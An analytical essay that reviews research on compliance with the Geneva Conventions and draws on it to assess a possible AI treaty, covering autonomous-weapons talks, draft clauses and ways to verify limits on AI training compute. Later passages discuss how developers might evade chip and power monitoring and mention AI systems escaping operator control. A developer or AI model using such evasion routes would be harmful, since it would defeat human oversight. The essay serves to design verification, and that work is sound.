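Two well-known studies reach different conclusions about whether joining the treaties affects how states fight. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) estimated how many civilians each side killed on purpose in every war between states from 1900 to 2003. It found no evidence that members of the Geneva Conventions, or of the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 (earlier treaties on how to wage war), killed fewer than non-members. This was also true when the member was a democracy or when both sides belonged to the treaty.

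Strategy mattered much more. States killed significantly more civilians in long wars, in wars with expansive aims such as conquest, and in wars of attrition or against guerrillas. Valentino and colleagues argue that armies kill civilians when they expect it to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. To measure strategy, they recorded the share of each war that a side spent on each method. The Boers, for example, fought the British as guerrillas for about 70% of the war of 1899 to 1902. The researchers had split each world war into several fronts, which could have let those two wars dominate the results, but the findings held when they left them out.

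Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, measured compliance with the rules themselves. He found that reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies were more likely to comply if they had ratified, but ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. Compliance was also worse on issues where individual soldiers had more scope to break the rules, such as the treatment of prisoners, than on issues where governments had more control, such as the use of poison gas.

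Morrow's book *Order within Anarchy* (2014) develops the argument. According to Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, its data cover wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow splits each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan in the Second World War, and grades each side's compliance on nine issues, including prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. When both sides had ratified, they were more likely to show restraint, but also more likely to answer a violation with one of their own. First violations tended to come early in a war. When the first one came late, the winning side was more likely to have committed it, presumably because it had less to fear from retaliation.

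The researchers disagree partly because they counted different things. Valentino and colleagues studied only the deliberate killing of civilians, which is hard for a treaty to prevent because an army that thinks massacre will win the war has a strong reason to go ahead. Also, no Geneva convention protected civilians in general before 1949. Morrow's nine issues include some on which an army gains very little by breaking the rules.

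The researchers also differed in whether they compared each side's conduct with its enemy's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a treaty each side keeps a rule half the time, whatever the other does. Both sides then keep it in 25% of wars, neither does in 25%, and only one does in 50%. Now suppose a treaty leads each side to copy the other, so that both keep the rule in half of all wars and neither does in the other half. Average compliance is 50% in both cases, so a researcher who compared only the averages would find no effect, while one who checked whether enemies behaved alike would find a very large one.

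This cannot explain the whole difference, because Morrow finds more restraint as well as more retaliation. But it shows that both studies could be right. Reciprocity prolongs good conduct and also helps bad conduct spread.

On paper, a state must treat its prisoners decently however the enemy treats the prisoners it holds. But Sean Watts argues in *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) that, in practice, reciprocity still strongly influences how states interpret and apply the rules, and Morrow's results support him. By banning reprisals against prisoners, the law therefore removes the threat that seems to secure much of the compliance. The ban is still a good rule, because the prisoners who would suffer from retaliation did nothing to provoke it. Protecting Powers and investigators were supposed to make up for the loss of that threat.

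### What the numbers cannot settle

Neither study can prove that a treaty caused anyone to behave better. A government that already intends to treat prisoners well has less reason to avoid ratifying, so members might have behaved better than non-members even without the treaty. Morrow partly accepts this. In his account, ratification works because the enemy learns from it what to expect, even if it doesn't change what the government wants.

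Chilton points out that this information becomes outdated. Every state has now ratified the 1949 conventions, many of them two or three generations ago, so an enemy can no longer infer much from membership about how a government will fight. Pressing reluctant states to ratify a new treaty could therefore make its membership list less informative. Universal membership also leaves researchers with no non-members to compare with members.

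Both studies also leave out civil wars, which make up most of today's fighting. Hyeran Jo, who built the compliance data with Morrow, later studied rebel groups in *Compliant Rebels* (2015) and found that those seeking legitimacy at home and abroad were more likely to respect humanitarian law. That is encouraging, because rebels had no part in writing the conventions, but it offers little hope for restraining groups that use atrocities to advertise themselves.

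German prison camps in the Second World War show how hard it is to isolate the effect of a treaty. About 4% of Germany's Western prisoners died, compared with 57% of its Soviet prisoners, according to figures Chilton takes from Morrow's book. The Western powers, unlike the Soviet Union, belonged to the 1929 prisoner convention, but Germany was also fighting a very different kind of war in the east. Germany and Britain each held prisoners from the other side, so both had a reason to treat them well. The treaty probably helped sustain this mutual restraint by setting out what each side owed, but it cannot account for most of such a large gap in death rates.

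### Visible violations and quiet compliance

The visible record of compliance is dreadful. There are around 130 armed conflicts in the world, and the Global IHL Initiative's *Humanity in war* cites more than 1,600 attacks on health-care facilities in 2024. According to an ICRC statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *The operational and humanitarian consequences of disregard for the rules of war*, the UN reported in April 2026 that 1,010 humanitarian workers had been killed in three years.

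These figures show how much suffering there is, but not how often armies obey. More wars will produce more violations even if the average soldier behaves no worse. Nobody counts the hospitals that gunners could have hit but didn't, and a pilot who calls off a strike rarely makes the news. The ICRC collects some examples of restraint in its online casebook, including a goatherd in Afghanistan whom soldiers spared and Filipino soldiers whom Syrian rebels treated as guests. These cases show that even rebels sometimes hold back, but the ICRC chose them for teaching, so they don't show how common restraint is.

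In a leaflet from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, foreign minister Ignazio Cassis says the conventions have saved millions of lives in recent decades. That is plausible, since armies have taken millions of prisoners since 1949 and most of them went home. But it is impossible to verify, because some captors would have spared their prisoners anyway, to encourage others to surrender or to get their own soldiers back.

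The Falklands war shows how hard it is to tell whether the conventions cause good conduct. Britain captured more than 11,000 Argentines, treated them well by most accounts and sent nearly all of them home within weeks. Both countries belonged to the conventions and had Protecting Powers. But the war was also short, and it was fought over a limited territory with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants. Valentino and colleagues would have expected few civilian deaths in such a war with or without a treaty.

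The long war of attrition in Ukraine is a harder test. Russia and Ukraine have exchanged thousands of prisoners since 2022, even while peace talks were stalled. Yet most of the released Ukrainian prisoners whom UN monitors interviewed described torture, and the monitors also documented abuse of Russian prisoners, mainly soon after capture. This contrast between exchanges and treatment fits Morrow's argument fairly well. Each government can count the soldiers it gets back and withhold its own prisoners if the other side cheats. But it can't observe how the other side treats the soldiers it still holds, and for much of the war Russia has kept the ICRC out of many of its detention sites.

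## What a Geneva-style convention for AI could copy

The Geneva Conventions seem to work best where each side can see what the other is doing and respond. People have called for copying them for digital technology since at least 2017, but they have meant rather different things by it.

### Two meanings of "Geneva"

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" at a security conference in San Francisco in February 2017. He argued that governments had begun to attack civilians in peacetime, when the Fourth Geneva Convention does not protect them. In Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), Smith cites North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony in retaliation for a film. Under his proposal, governments would promise not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure and not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They would also tell software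 makers about security flaws instead of stockpiling them.

Smith wanted an independent organisation to investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. Technology companies would fill the role of the Red Cross, as a "neutral Digital Switzerland" that helped victims everywhere and took part in no attacks. That November he compared the companies to medics who treat anyone injured, according to CyberScoop (2017).

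Governments never negotiated the treaty. *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a comment in a Michigan law journal, had correctly predicted that the companies' own pledge was most likely to succeed, because companies can adopt standards faster than states. In April 2018, 34 technology companies promised not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent people and businesses.

In the computing magazine *Ubiquity*, Chavali, Johnson and Denning use the phrase "Geneva Convention for AI" more loosely. They compare AI rules in the European Union, the United States, China, India and Canada, find that they differ, and call for shared principles and cross-border rules. *Redefining Reality*, a summary of their article by the software vendor OwnYourAI, lists eleven principles, from transparency and privacy to a ban on using AI for biological weapons. It also adapts ideas from the law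 of war to AI. For example, proportionality in war forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. In its version for AI, this means weighing a system's risks against its benefits.

Smith's proposal is much closer to the original Geneva Conventions because it bans specific acts. A prison guard who has read the third Geneva Convention knows that he may not beat a prisoner, and a government that had signed Smith's treaty would know that it may not hack a power station. A promise of fairness and transparency gives a developer much less guidance. Eleven principles of that kind might still help governments write compatible laws, but calling them a Geneva convention would mean little more than that they are worldwide and serious.

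### The talks on autonomous weapons

The closest thing to a real negotiation is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who switches one on may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Governments are arguing over whether to add specific prohibitions to the humanitarian law that already applies.

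States are discussing autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 members decide by consensus. They agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. After the members' review conference in December 2021, the ICRC (2021) regretted that they had missed an opportunity to move towards binding rules.

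From 2024 to 2026, an expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings working on text that a future agreement on autonomous weapons might contain. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the result at a preparatory meeting, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text characterises the weapons, requires human judgement and control, lists ways to reduce risk during a weapon's life, and covers responsibility when something goes wrong. The group adopted it by consensus in September 2026 but left open whether it would become law.

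To reach that consensus, negotiators changed widely supported passages at the insistence of Russia and the United States, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version lost its references to ethics, to predictability and explainability, and to the design and development of the weapons. The loss of "design and development" is the most discouraging for an AI council, because two major military powers were much less willing to discuss how engineers build a weapon than how armies use it.

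By then 76 states wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. In October, 163 states backed a similar call in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then asked the review conference in Geneva to open negotiations. Early on 21 November the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. The expert group will also recommend whether the accord should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

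Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty is still possible. She has a point, because Russia, China and the United States have all accepted a text that describes the weapons and calls for human control of them. But it took more than a decade to get that far, and the same conference could not even review how well members were complying with the existing protocols, because members disagreed about procedure.

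Opponents of landmines met the same obstacle in 1996. Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and they finished a ban the following year. Another group of states banned cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same and at least bind themselves. A treaty on frontier AI training negotiated this way would achieve very little, because almost all such training takes place in the United States and China, two of the countries most likely to stay out.

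### Peacetime and private companies

The Geneva Conventions mostly govern what armies do once a war has begun, whereas companies train frontier models in peacetime. But some Geneva duties apply before any war starts. Members must teach the conventions to their troops and pass laws against grave breaches. Article 36 of Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to check whether international law would forbid its use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) cites this duty in arguing for stronger safeguards throughout a weapon's life.

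However, each state carries out that review itself and need not publish the result. And a general-purpose model sold to the public isn't a weapon, even if somebody could use it to make one. The Geneva analogy mostly fails here, and disarmament treaties are a better model. The treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions ban development and production as well as use, in both peace and war, as Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) sets out.

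The difference between armies and companies is easier to overcome. A state controls its soldiers through orders, manuals and courts martial. It can't control AI developers that way, but it can pass laws that bind them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to apply its prohibitions to the people and companies on its territory, and chemical companies have operated under these rules since the 1990s. An AI treaty could do the same wherever the government was willing to regulate its developers, which the American government mostly isn't at present. Unlike a soldier, though, a company can move its work abroad.

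### What outsiders can see

The threat of retaliation seems to secure much of the compliance with the Geneva Conventions, but it can't deter a breach that nobody notices. A prisoner of war has a family and a government that will notice if he goes missing, whereas a banned training run has no such victim. People living near a data centre may notice the power lines, but they can't tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The analogy therefore fails for training unless states find another way to check what the chips are doing.

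It holds much better for accidents that affect someone else. Hugging Face could study what OpenAI's agents had done because the agents had acted on Hugging Face's own systems. If somebody's AI agent attacks a state's hospital or power grid, that state has its own evidence and a reason to complain.

### Many small breaches or one large one

Most violations of the Geneva Conventions do limited harm, terrible as it is for the victims. If an army used to mistreat half of its prisoners and now mistreats one in twenty, the rules have done a lot of good, even though soldiers still break them every day. The harm from ordinary misuse of AI also adds up case by case.

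For some dangers, a single breach of a safety rule could be enough to cause the harm. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that each developer able to build a system that dangerous has the same chance of keeping the rule in a given year, independently of the others.

| Chance that each developer keeps the rule | Chance of at least one breach with 20 developers | Chance of at least one breach with 2 developers |
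|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than 99.9% | 75% |
| 90% | 88% | 19% |
| 95% | 64% | 10% |
| 99% | 18% | 2% |

A treaty that raised compliance from 50% to 95% would prevent nine-tenths of the breaches. That would be a great success if the total harm depended on the number of breaches. But if one breach is enough to cause a catastrophe and there are 20 developers, the chance of a catastrophe falls only from near certainty to 64%. In that case, reducing the number of developers from 20 to two would lower the risk more than raising compliance from 95% to 99%, but Geneva-style rules do nothing to keep the number of developers small.

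### Rules for things that do not exist yet

The 1864 convention came five years after the Battle of Solferino, where the Swiss businessman Henri Dunant saw thousands of wounded men left without care. Its drafters knew what they were asking of armies because commanders had often made local agreements to spare each other's hospitals, whereas the drafters of an AI treaty would partly be writing rules for systems that nobody has built.

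States have tried to restrict new military technology before, with mixed results. In 1899 a conference in The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. Aeroplanes arrived before the ban ran out. Germany and France declined to renew it in 1907, and aircraft were bombing cities within a decade.

The protocol on blinding lasers did better. In 1995 the members of the conventional weapons convention banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them in war. Human Rights Watch's 2020 report cites this as proof that states can prohibit a new weapon without stopping useful research, since surgeons still use lasers to operate on eyes. It's a fair precedent for a narrow ban. But the United States and China had already developed such weapons, so the drafters could see what they were banning,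 and armies had little need for them. A ban on superintelligence would have neither advantage. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would at least concern a harm everyone understands, whatever the models of 2030 look like.

### No Red Cross for AI

AI has no equivalent of the ICRC, which was founded in 1863 and had decades of experience by the time of the 1949 conventions. Smith wanted technology companies to fill that role for cyberattacks. That was doubtful, and it makes even less sense for frontier AI because the rules are meant to restrain the companies themselves, whereas the ICRC does not run the prison camps it visits. The UN's scientific panel is more neutral but has no right to enter a laboratory. The national AI safety institutes have some access but answer to their governments.

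Under Smith's plan, the investigating organisation would publish its findings and name the guilty state, whereas the ICRC gets into prisons by keeping its findings confidential. If an AI convention copied this, governments would be unlikely to tell the organisation about accidents, because it might publicly blame them. The drafters would therefore need one body to receive confidential warnings and another to judge violations.

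So the analogy fails here for now, though a custodian could start with modest work and take on more over time. The ICRC's tracing agency earns trust by passing on the names of prisoners, which both sides want even while they are fighting. An office in a neutral country might earn trust in a similar way by passing on warnings of AI accidents, but that would take years.

### Three draft clauses

Cordula Droege of the ICRC describes the treaty it wants on autonomous weapons as one of "red lines that should never be crossed", according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. Other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits. A convention on AI could take the same form. Three red lines already have some support among governments or developers, and a short text might read:

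- Only a human being may decide to use a nuclear weapon. No state shall enable an AI system to launch one without that decision.
- No state shall use AI to develop biological weapons. Each state shall require developers on its territory to test whether their models can help anyone make such weapons, and to prevent such help before releasing a model.
- Each state shall notify every affected state and the convention's secretariat within 72 hours of learning of a serious AI incident on its territory. An incident is serious if an AI system kills someone, escapes its operators' control or enters other people's computers without permission, or if someone steals the weights of a frontier model.

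Whether Geneva-style rules for AI would work depends on how clear the required conduct is, how easily outsiders could notice a breach, and whether states could uphold the rules through reciprocity.

#### Nuclear launch

Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording quoted by BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). In a foreword to a policy briefing for the Future of Life Institute (2025), Aguirre observes that most leaders and experts agree that AI should not control the launch of nuclear weapons. The limits of such a clause are less clear, because it is still unsettled how far AI may gather and arrange the information on which a leader decides.

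Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words for different levels of automation, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. But a broader clause could lose the support of the states that matter most. In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear "command, control and communications systems", not only over the decision to fire, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Britain, France and the United States all voted against it, although they had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of the decision to fire.

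Outsiders would almost certainly not notice a breach. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if a nuclear strike cut off the leadership, and the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s. Perimeter reportedly kept a few officers in the chain, and software that replaced them would be easier to hide than a bunker. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the existing American and Chinese arrangements on AI as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor November's understanding on military AI.

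The clause depends less on reciprocity than most rules do, because a government that lets a machine start a nuclear war endangers itself first. It therefore has a reason to comply even if its rival cheats. The exception is a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders, the situation Perimeter was designed for.

#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans these weapons, whether or not AI helps to make them. It allows work with germs for peaceful purposes and obliges members to help one another with it. That test of purpose works fairly well for a laboratory with a known owner and a visible stock of germs, but badly for a chatbot, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may type the same question. The draft clause adds a duty on developers to test their models. This duty won't be clear until someone writes the tests, which the treaty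 would have to leave to a technical annex.

A state could hide its use of AI in a secret weapons programme, just as the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat, but outsiders can test models that are on the market. Anyone with an account can ask a model a question and see whether it answers, and an open-weight model is even easier to examine. An American institute could check a Chinese release without Beijing's permission, and vice versa, whereas inspecting a prison camp requires the cooperation of the state that runs it. The testers would need to be few and trustworthy, because a model that fails the most serious tests gives them dangerous instructions. They would also have to try removing an open-weight model's safeguards, since other users will.

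No government would respond to a dangerous foreign model by releasing one of its own, because a disease created with that model could reach its own cities. For the same reason, each country gains by restraining its own developers even when others don't. Developers are usually tempted to loosen safeguards for commercial reasons, because strict ones block some legitimate scientists, who may then switch to a competitor. A universal rule reduces this temptation because every competitor has to refuse the same requests.

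#### Notice of incidents

The draft lists the events that count as "serious" because a state with something to hide could exploit a vague term. The 72 hours start when the state learns of an incident, which would give governments a reason not to ask about incidents. Each member would therefore need a domestic law requiring companies to report incidents to the government promptly. There are workable precedents for both company and state reporting. European data-protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a serious breach of personal data. Under the International Health Regulations, a state has 48 hours to assess a possible health emergency and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization.

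Other states sometimes find out about an accident that a government hasn't reported. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the accident, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. An AI agent that attacks a foreign company also leaves evidence abroad, but if it escapes control inside its developer's own network, outsiders may never find out. The notification clause would therefore work best for the incidents that states are most likely to hear about anyway, though it would get them the details sooner.

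Reciprocity works far better for this clause than for the other two. Every report gives the other members useful information, and if a government stays silent, they can retaliate without killing anyone by sharing less with it. But a government that reports honestly will look more accident-prone than one that doesn't, so the treaty should bar members from using a prompt report as grounds for a penalty.

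A 72-hour limit is far too slow for a crisis. The experts in The Straits Times' article warn that if an AI agent got into a nuclear command network, the other government might have minutes to decide whether it was under attack. Jiang wants a military hotline for such cases. The clause would help other countries patch the same weakness, and three days is soon enough for that.

### Norms and the single violator

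None of the three clauses carries a penalty. Their defenders can reply that rules change behaviour without penalties, because governments write the rules into manuals and laws that officials then follow from habit. Human Rights Watch argued in a 2020 report that a clear ban also creates a stigma that can influence states outside the treaty. The United States never joined the landmine ban, but its forces hardly used antipersonnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Inside an AI company, an engineer pressed to skip a biological test could point to the rule, and so could the company's lawyers and insurers.

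The landmine ban also shows how a norm can weaken. In 2024 the United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. The ban had held well while the treaty's members saw little need for mines. If governments came to believe an AI race would decide their survival, they would be under at least as much pressure to leave an AI convention.

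A harsher objection is that with superintelligence, one violator may be enough to cause a catastrophe. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website to accompany a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, credits the nuclear non-proliferation treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but also lists the four countries that got the bomb outside the treaty or after leaving it. According to the draft, a single superintelligence built outside an AI treaty would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

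If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, nobody should rely on a norm to prevent it. The objection is much weaker against the notice clause, because one government's silence does not stop the others from warning each other. It partly applies to the biological clause. One reckless developer could be enough to cause a pandemic, but each model that refuses to help leaves one fewer way to make a weapon and may allow more time to improve defences. A norm that makes a catastrophe less likely is still worth having, as long as governments don't rely on it alone for protection.

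### Limits that have to change

For limits on training, researchers more often look to nuclear weapons than to the Geneva Conventions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make the nuclear comparison. Some of them treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium, a scarce physical input that states can count and withhold, which makes the nuclear analogy the better guide to a training limit. The analogy also has serious weaknesses, because AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies build it, it is hard to detect, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz still finds the comparison valuable, partly because it helps identify what won't work. One study in the review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the non-proliferation treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other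 and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The United States and China do not yet see AI that way. The nuclear treaty's members also struggle to reach consensus, and its latest review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreement (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026).

For decades the IAEA has treated eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a state to make a nuclear bomb, and it can keep using that figure because the physics doesn't change. No comparable figure for AI will last if the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 700 in the six years the United States took to ratify the 1949 Geneva Conventions.

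None of the three draft clauses contains a number that better algorithms would make obsolete. They also require little of countries without frontier AI, and they work better if all of those countries join, since any of them might host a careless developer or suffer an attack. A training limit restrains only a handful of states, and if all 193 UN members had to approve each change to it, it would probably never keep up with improving algorithms.

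Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, suggest combining the two kinds of rule in a framework convention, where states accept general duties first and add details later in protocols. They warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective, and they would include specific obligations from the start wherever states already agree. The three clauses could serve as those obligations. Villalobos and Maas also warn against copying institutions because of a loose analogy. How members can change the rules matters more than the treaty's structure. The conventional weapons convention already has a main treaty with protocols, but it has stalled on autonomous weapons because every new protocol needs consensus.

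The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a better way to change its rules. If its members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, as long as it includes a majority of both the developing countries and the other members. The new limits bind all members without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

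An AI council could divide its powers the same way. Its members could quickly lower the amount of compute that triggers a safety test, but they would need each state's consent for any new kind of restriction. A ceiling on training would also have to require consent, since the United States and China would probably not let a majority halt a training run.

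## Checking compliance and answering breaches

Members of an AI council would accept limits on training only if they could check whether the others were complying. They would need to know how many AI chips each country has, which data centres hold them and whether those chips are training a large model. They would also need to know whether developers ran the safety tests they reported and whether governments were hiding accidents.

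*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides most of this work into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that nobody has a large amount of undeclared computing somewhere else. A power meter in a declared data centre cannot reveal a secret one, so the council would need several methods at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods for readiness. The table draws on both papers.

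| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Where a country says its chips are | Whatever the country leaves out | Size and location of data centres | Ready |
| Chip tracking | Where new chips go | Chips sold before tracking began | Customers and orders | Needs engineering, but no new science |
| Inspections | Whether a site matches its declaration | Unsuspected sites, and work between visits | Equipment, and possibly code and model weights | Ready |
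| Satellites and electricity records | Large data centres | Small or disguised ones | Few | Ready for large sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and the reasons for them | Small, loyal teams | Anything the witness knows | Ready |
| Intelligence | Potentially any breach | Hard to predict | The spying state's own sources | Ready |
| Meters and taps in data centres | Whether chips are training a model | Well-disguised training | Patterns of use; for taps, the data itself | Early research |
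| Security features in chips | How much computing a chip does, and of what kind | Older chips and skilled tampering | Potentially code, data and weights | Years away |

Ansari's main finding is discouraging for a treaty: the hardware methods that international verification needs most are the least mature.

### Finding the chips

Under the draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to hand over a register of its chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. If a country lied, an inspector who found an unlisted cluster would have proof of a breach without having to work out what the chips had been computing.

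New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes tracking each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Inspectors would have to do the same for chips made in China's own factories.

A chip can also help to prove its location. A server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. An owner could disconnect the chip, but the missing replies would give inspectors a reason to visit.

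Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had located the facilities that house just 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large facilities.

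The size of a hidden data centre determines how easily others can find it and how quickly it can break a rule. The times below assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier estimate for Russia.

| H100 chips at the site | What might give it away | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Its size and enormous power supply | 7 hours | 29 days |
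| 10,000 | Cooling equipment too large for the building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Almost nothing, since it fits in a shipping container | 10 months | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but missed all the smaller ones in its sample. Satellites could therefore help check compliance with a rule that applies from 10²⁶ operations, because finishing such a run within a year takes about 8,000 chips. They couldn't do the same for the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴, which someone could break in ten months with a container of 100 chips. If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, a limit that starts at 10²⁶ will have to drop to 10²⁴ in just over four years.

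This assumes nobody is trying very hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. But the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a developer could also cheat by splitting a large training run among several small, innocent-looking data centres. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with frontier models.

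### Watching what the chips do

Inside a declared data centre, inspectors have to tell training from inference (running a finished model for its users). In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate in step, exchange their results and start again, so the building's power use has a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that an outside power meter, which never touches the model, can pick up this rhythm even when the operator hides the training among declared inference and tries to disguise it. Over a long run, the test caught most cheats within a day. But the method depends on chips working in step, so a developer might escape it by letting them fall out of step.

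Other researchers are moving the sensor closer to the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses measurements of the current drawn by a real Nvidia H200 while training episodes were hidden in declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes a device on the cable that links a data centre to the outside world. The device, so far only a schematic design, would record the traffic so that inspectors could later compare it with the owner's declaration.

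Baker and colleagues describe a way to combine such measurements with spot checks. The operator declares every job its chips have done. Inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, then check that the declared jobs add up to the total computing estimated from the meters. But if the figures for a data centre with 100,000 chips are accurate only to within 10%, the owner could hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in ten months.

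A counter inside each chip could be more exact. H100s already have counters that track their operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, so the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. A purpose-built meter would take between 18 months and four years to develop, according to an estimate that Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread enough.

The owner of a chip can also take it apart. Ansari argues that a meter needs to reveal tampering rather than withstand every attack, since even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. A hidden flaw added at the factory is more worrying because it would affect every chip. China would have to trust the meters in American-designed chips, and the United States those in Huawei's.

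Until the technology matures, Scher and colleagues would put inspectors in the data centres and switch off any chips whose use they could not verify. American and Chinese officials would then be working inside each other's data centres, near some of the world's most valuable trade secrets. The draft allows less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, such as military ones. Governments would probably insist on that, but they would also be most likely to put a secret project at those sites.

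### People who talk

A secret training run needs engineers, and some of them may feel obliged to report it. The draft treaty would cancel any contract that stops them from reporting a breach, and offer asylum to them and their families. Whether anyone comes forward depends partly on how many people know. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure that year is 63% for a project with 100 staff and 18% for one with 20. A government could lower these odds by choosing the most loyal people and threatening the rest.

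Interviews might help because the field is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. If dozens of them stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, other countries would notice. But it would be unpleasant for a treaty to require regular interviews with scientists who have done nothing wrong.

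Spies can find evidence that inspectors never see. Their governments may be reluctant to share it because doing so could expose a source, and even if they do, other governments may not believe it. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and it was wrong. A tip from a rival's intelligence service should therefore lead to an inspection before anyone is punished.

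### A treaty that depends on tests

Outsiders can test a released model, but only the developer has access to one still in training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which a national AI safety institute would test a model at intervals, with access to its inner workings, once its training run passed a compute threshold. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and management. If the institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to ensure that development paused.

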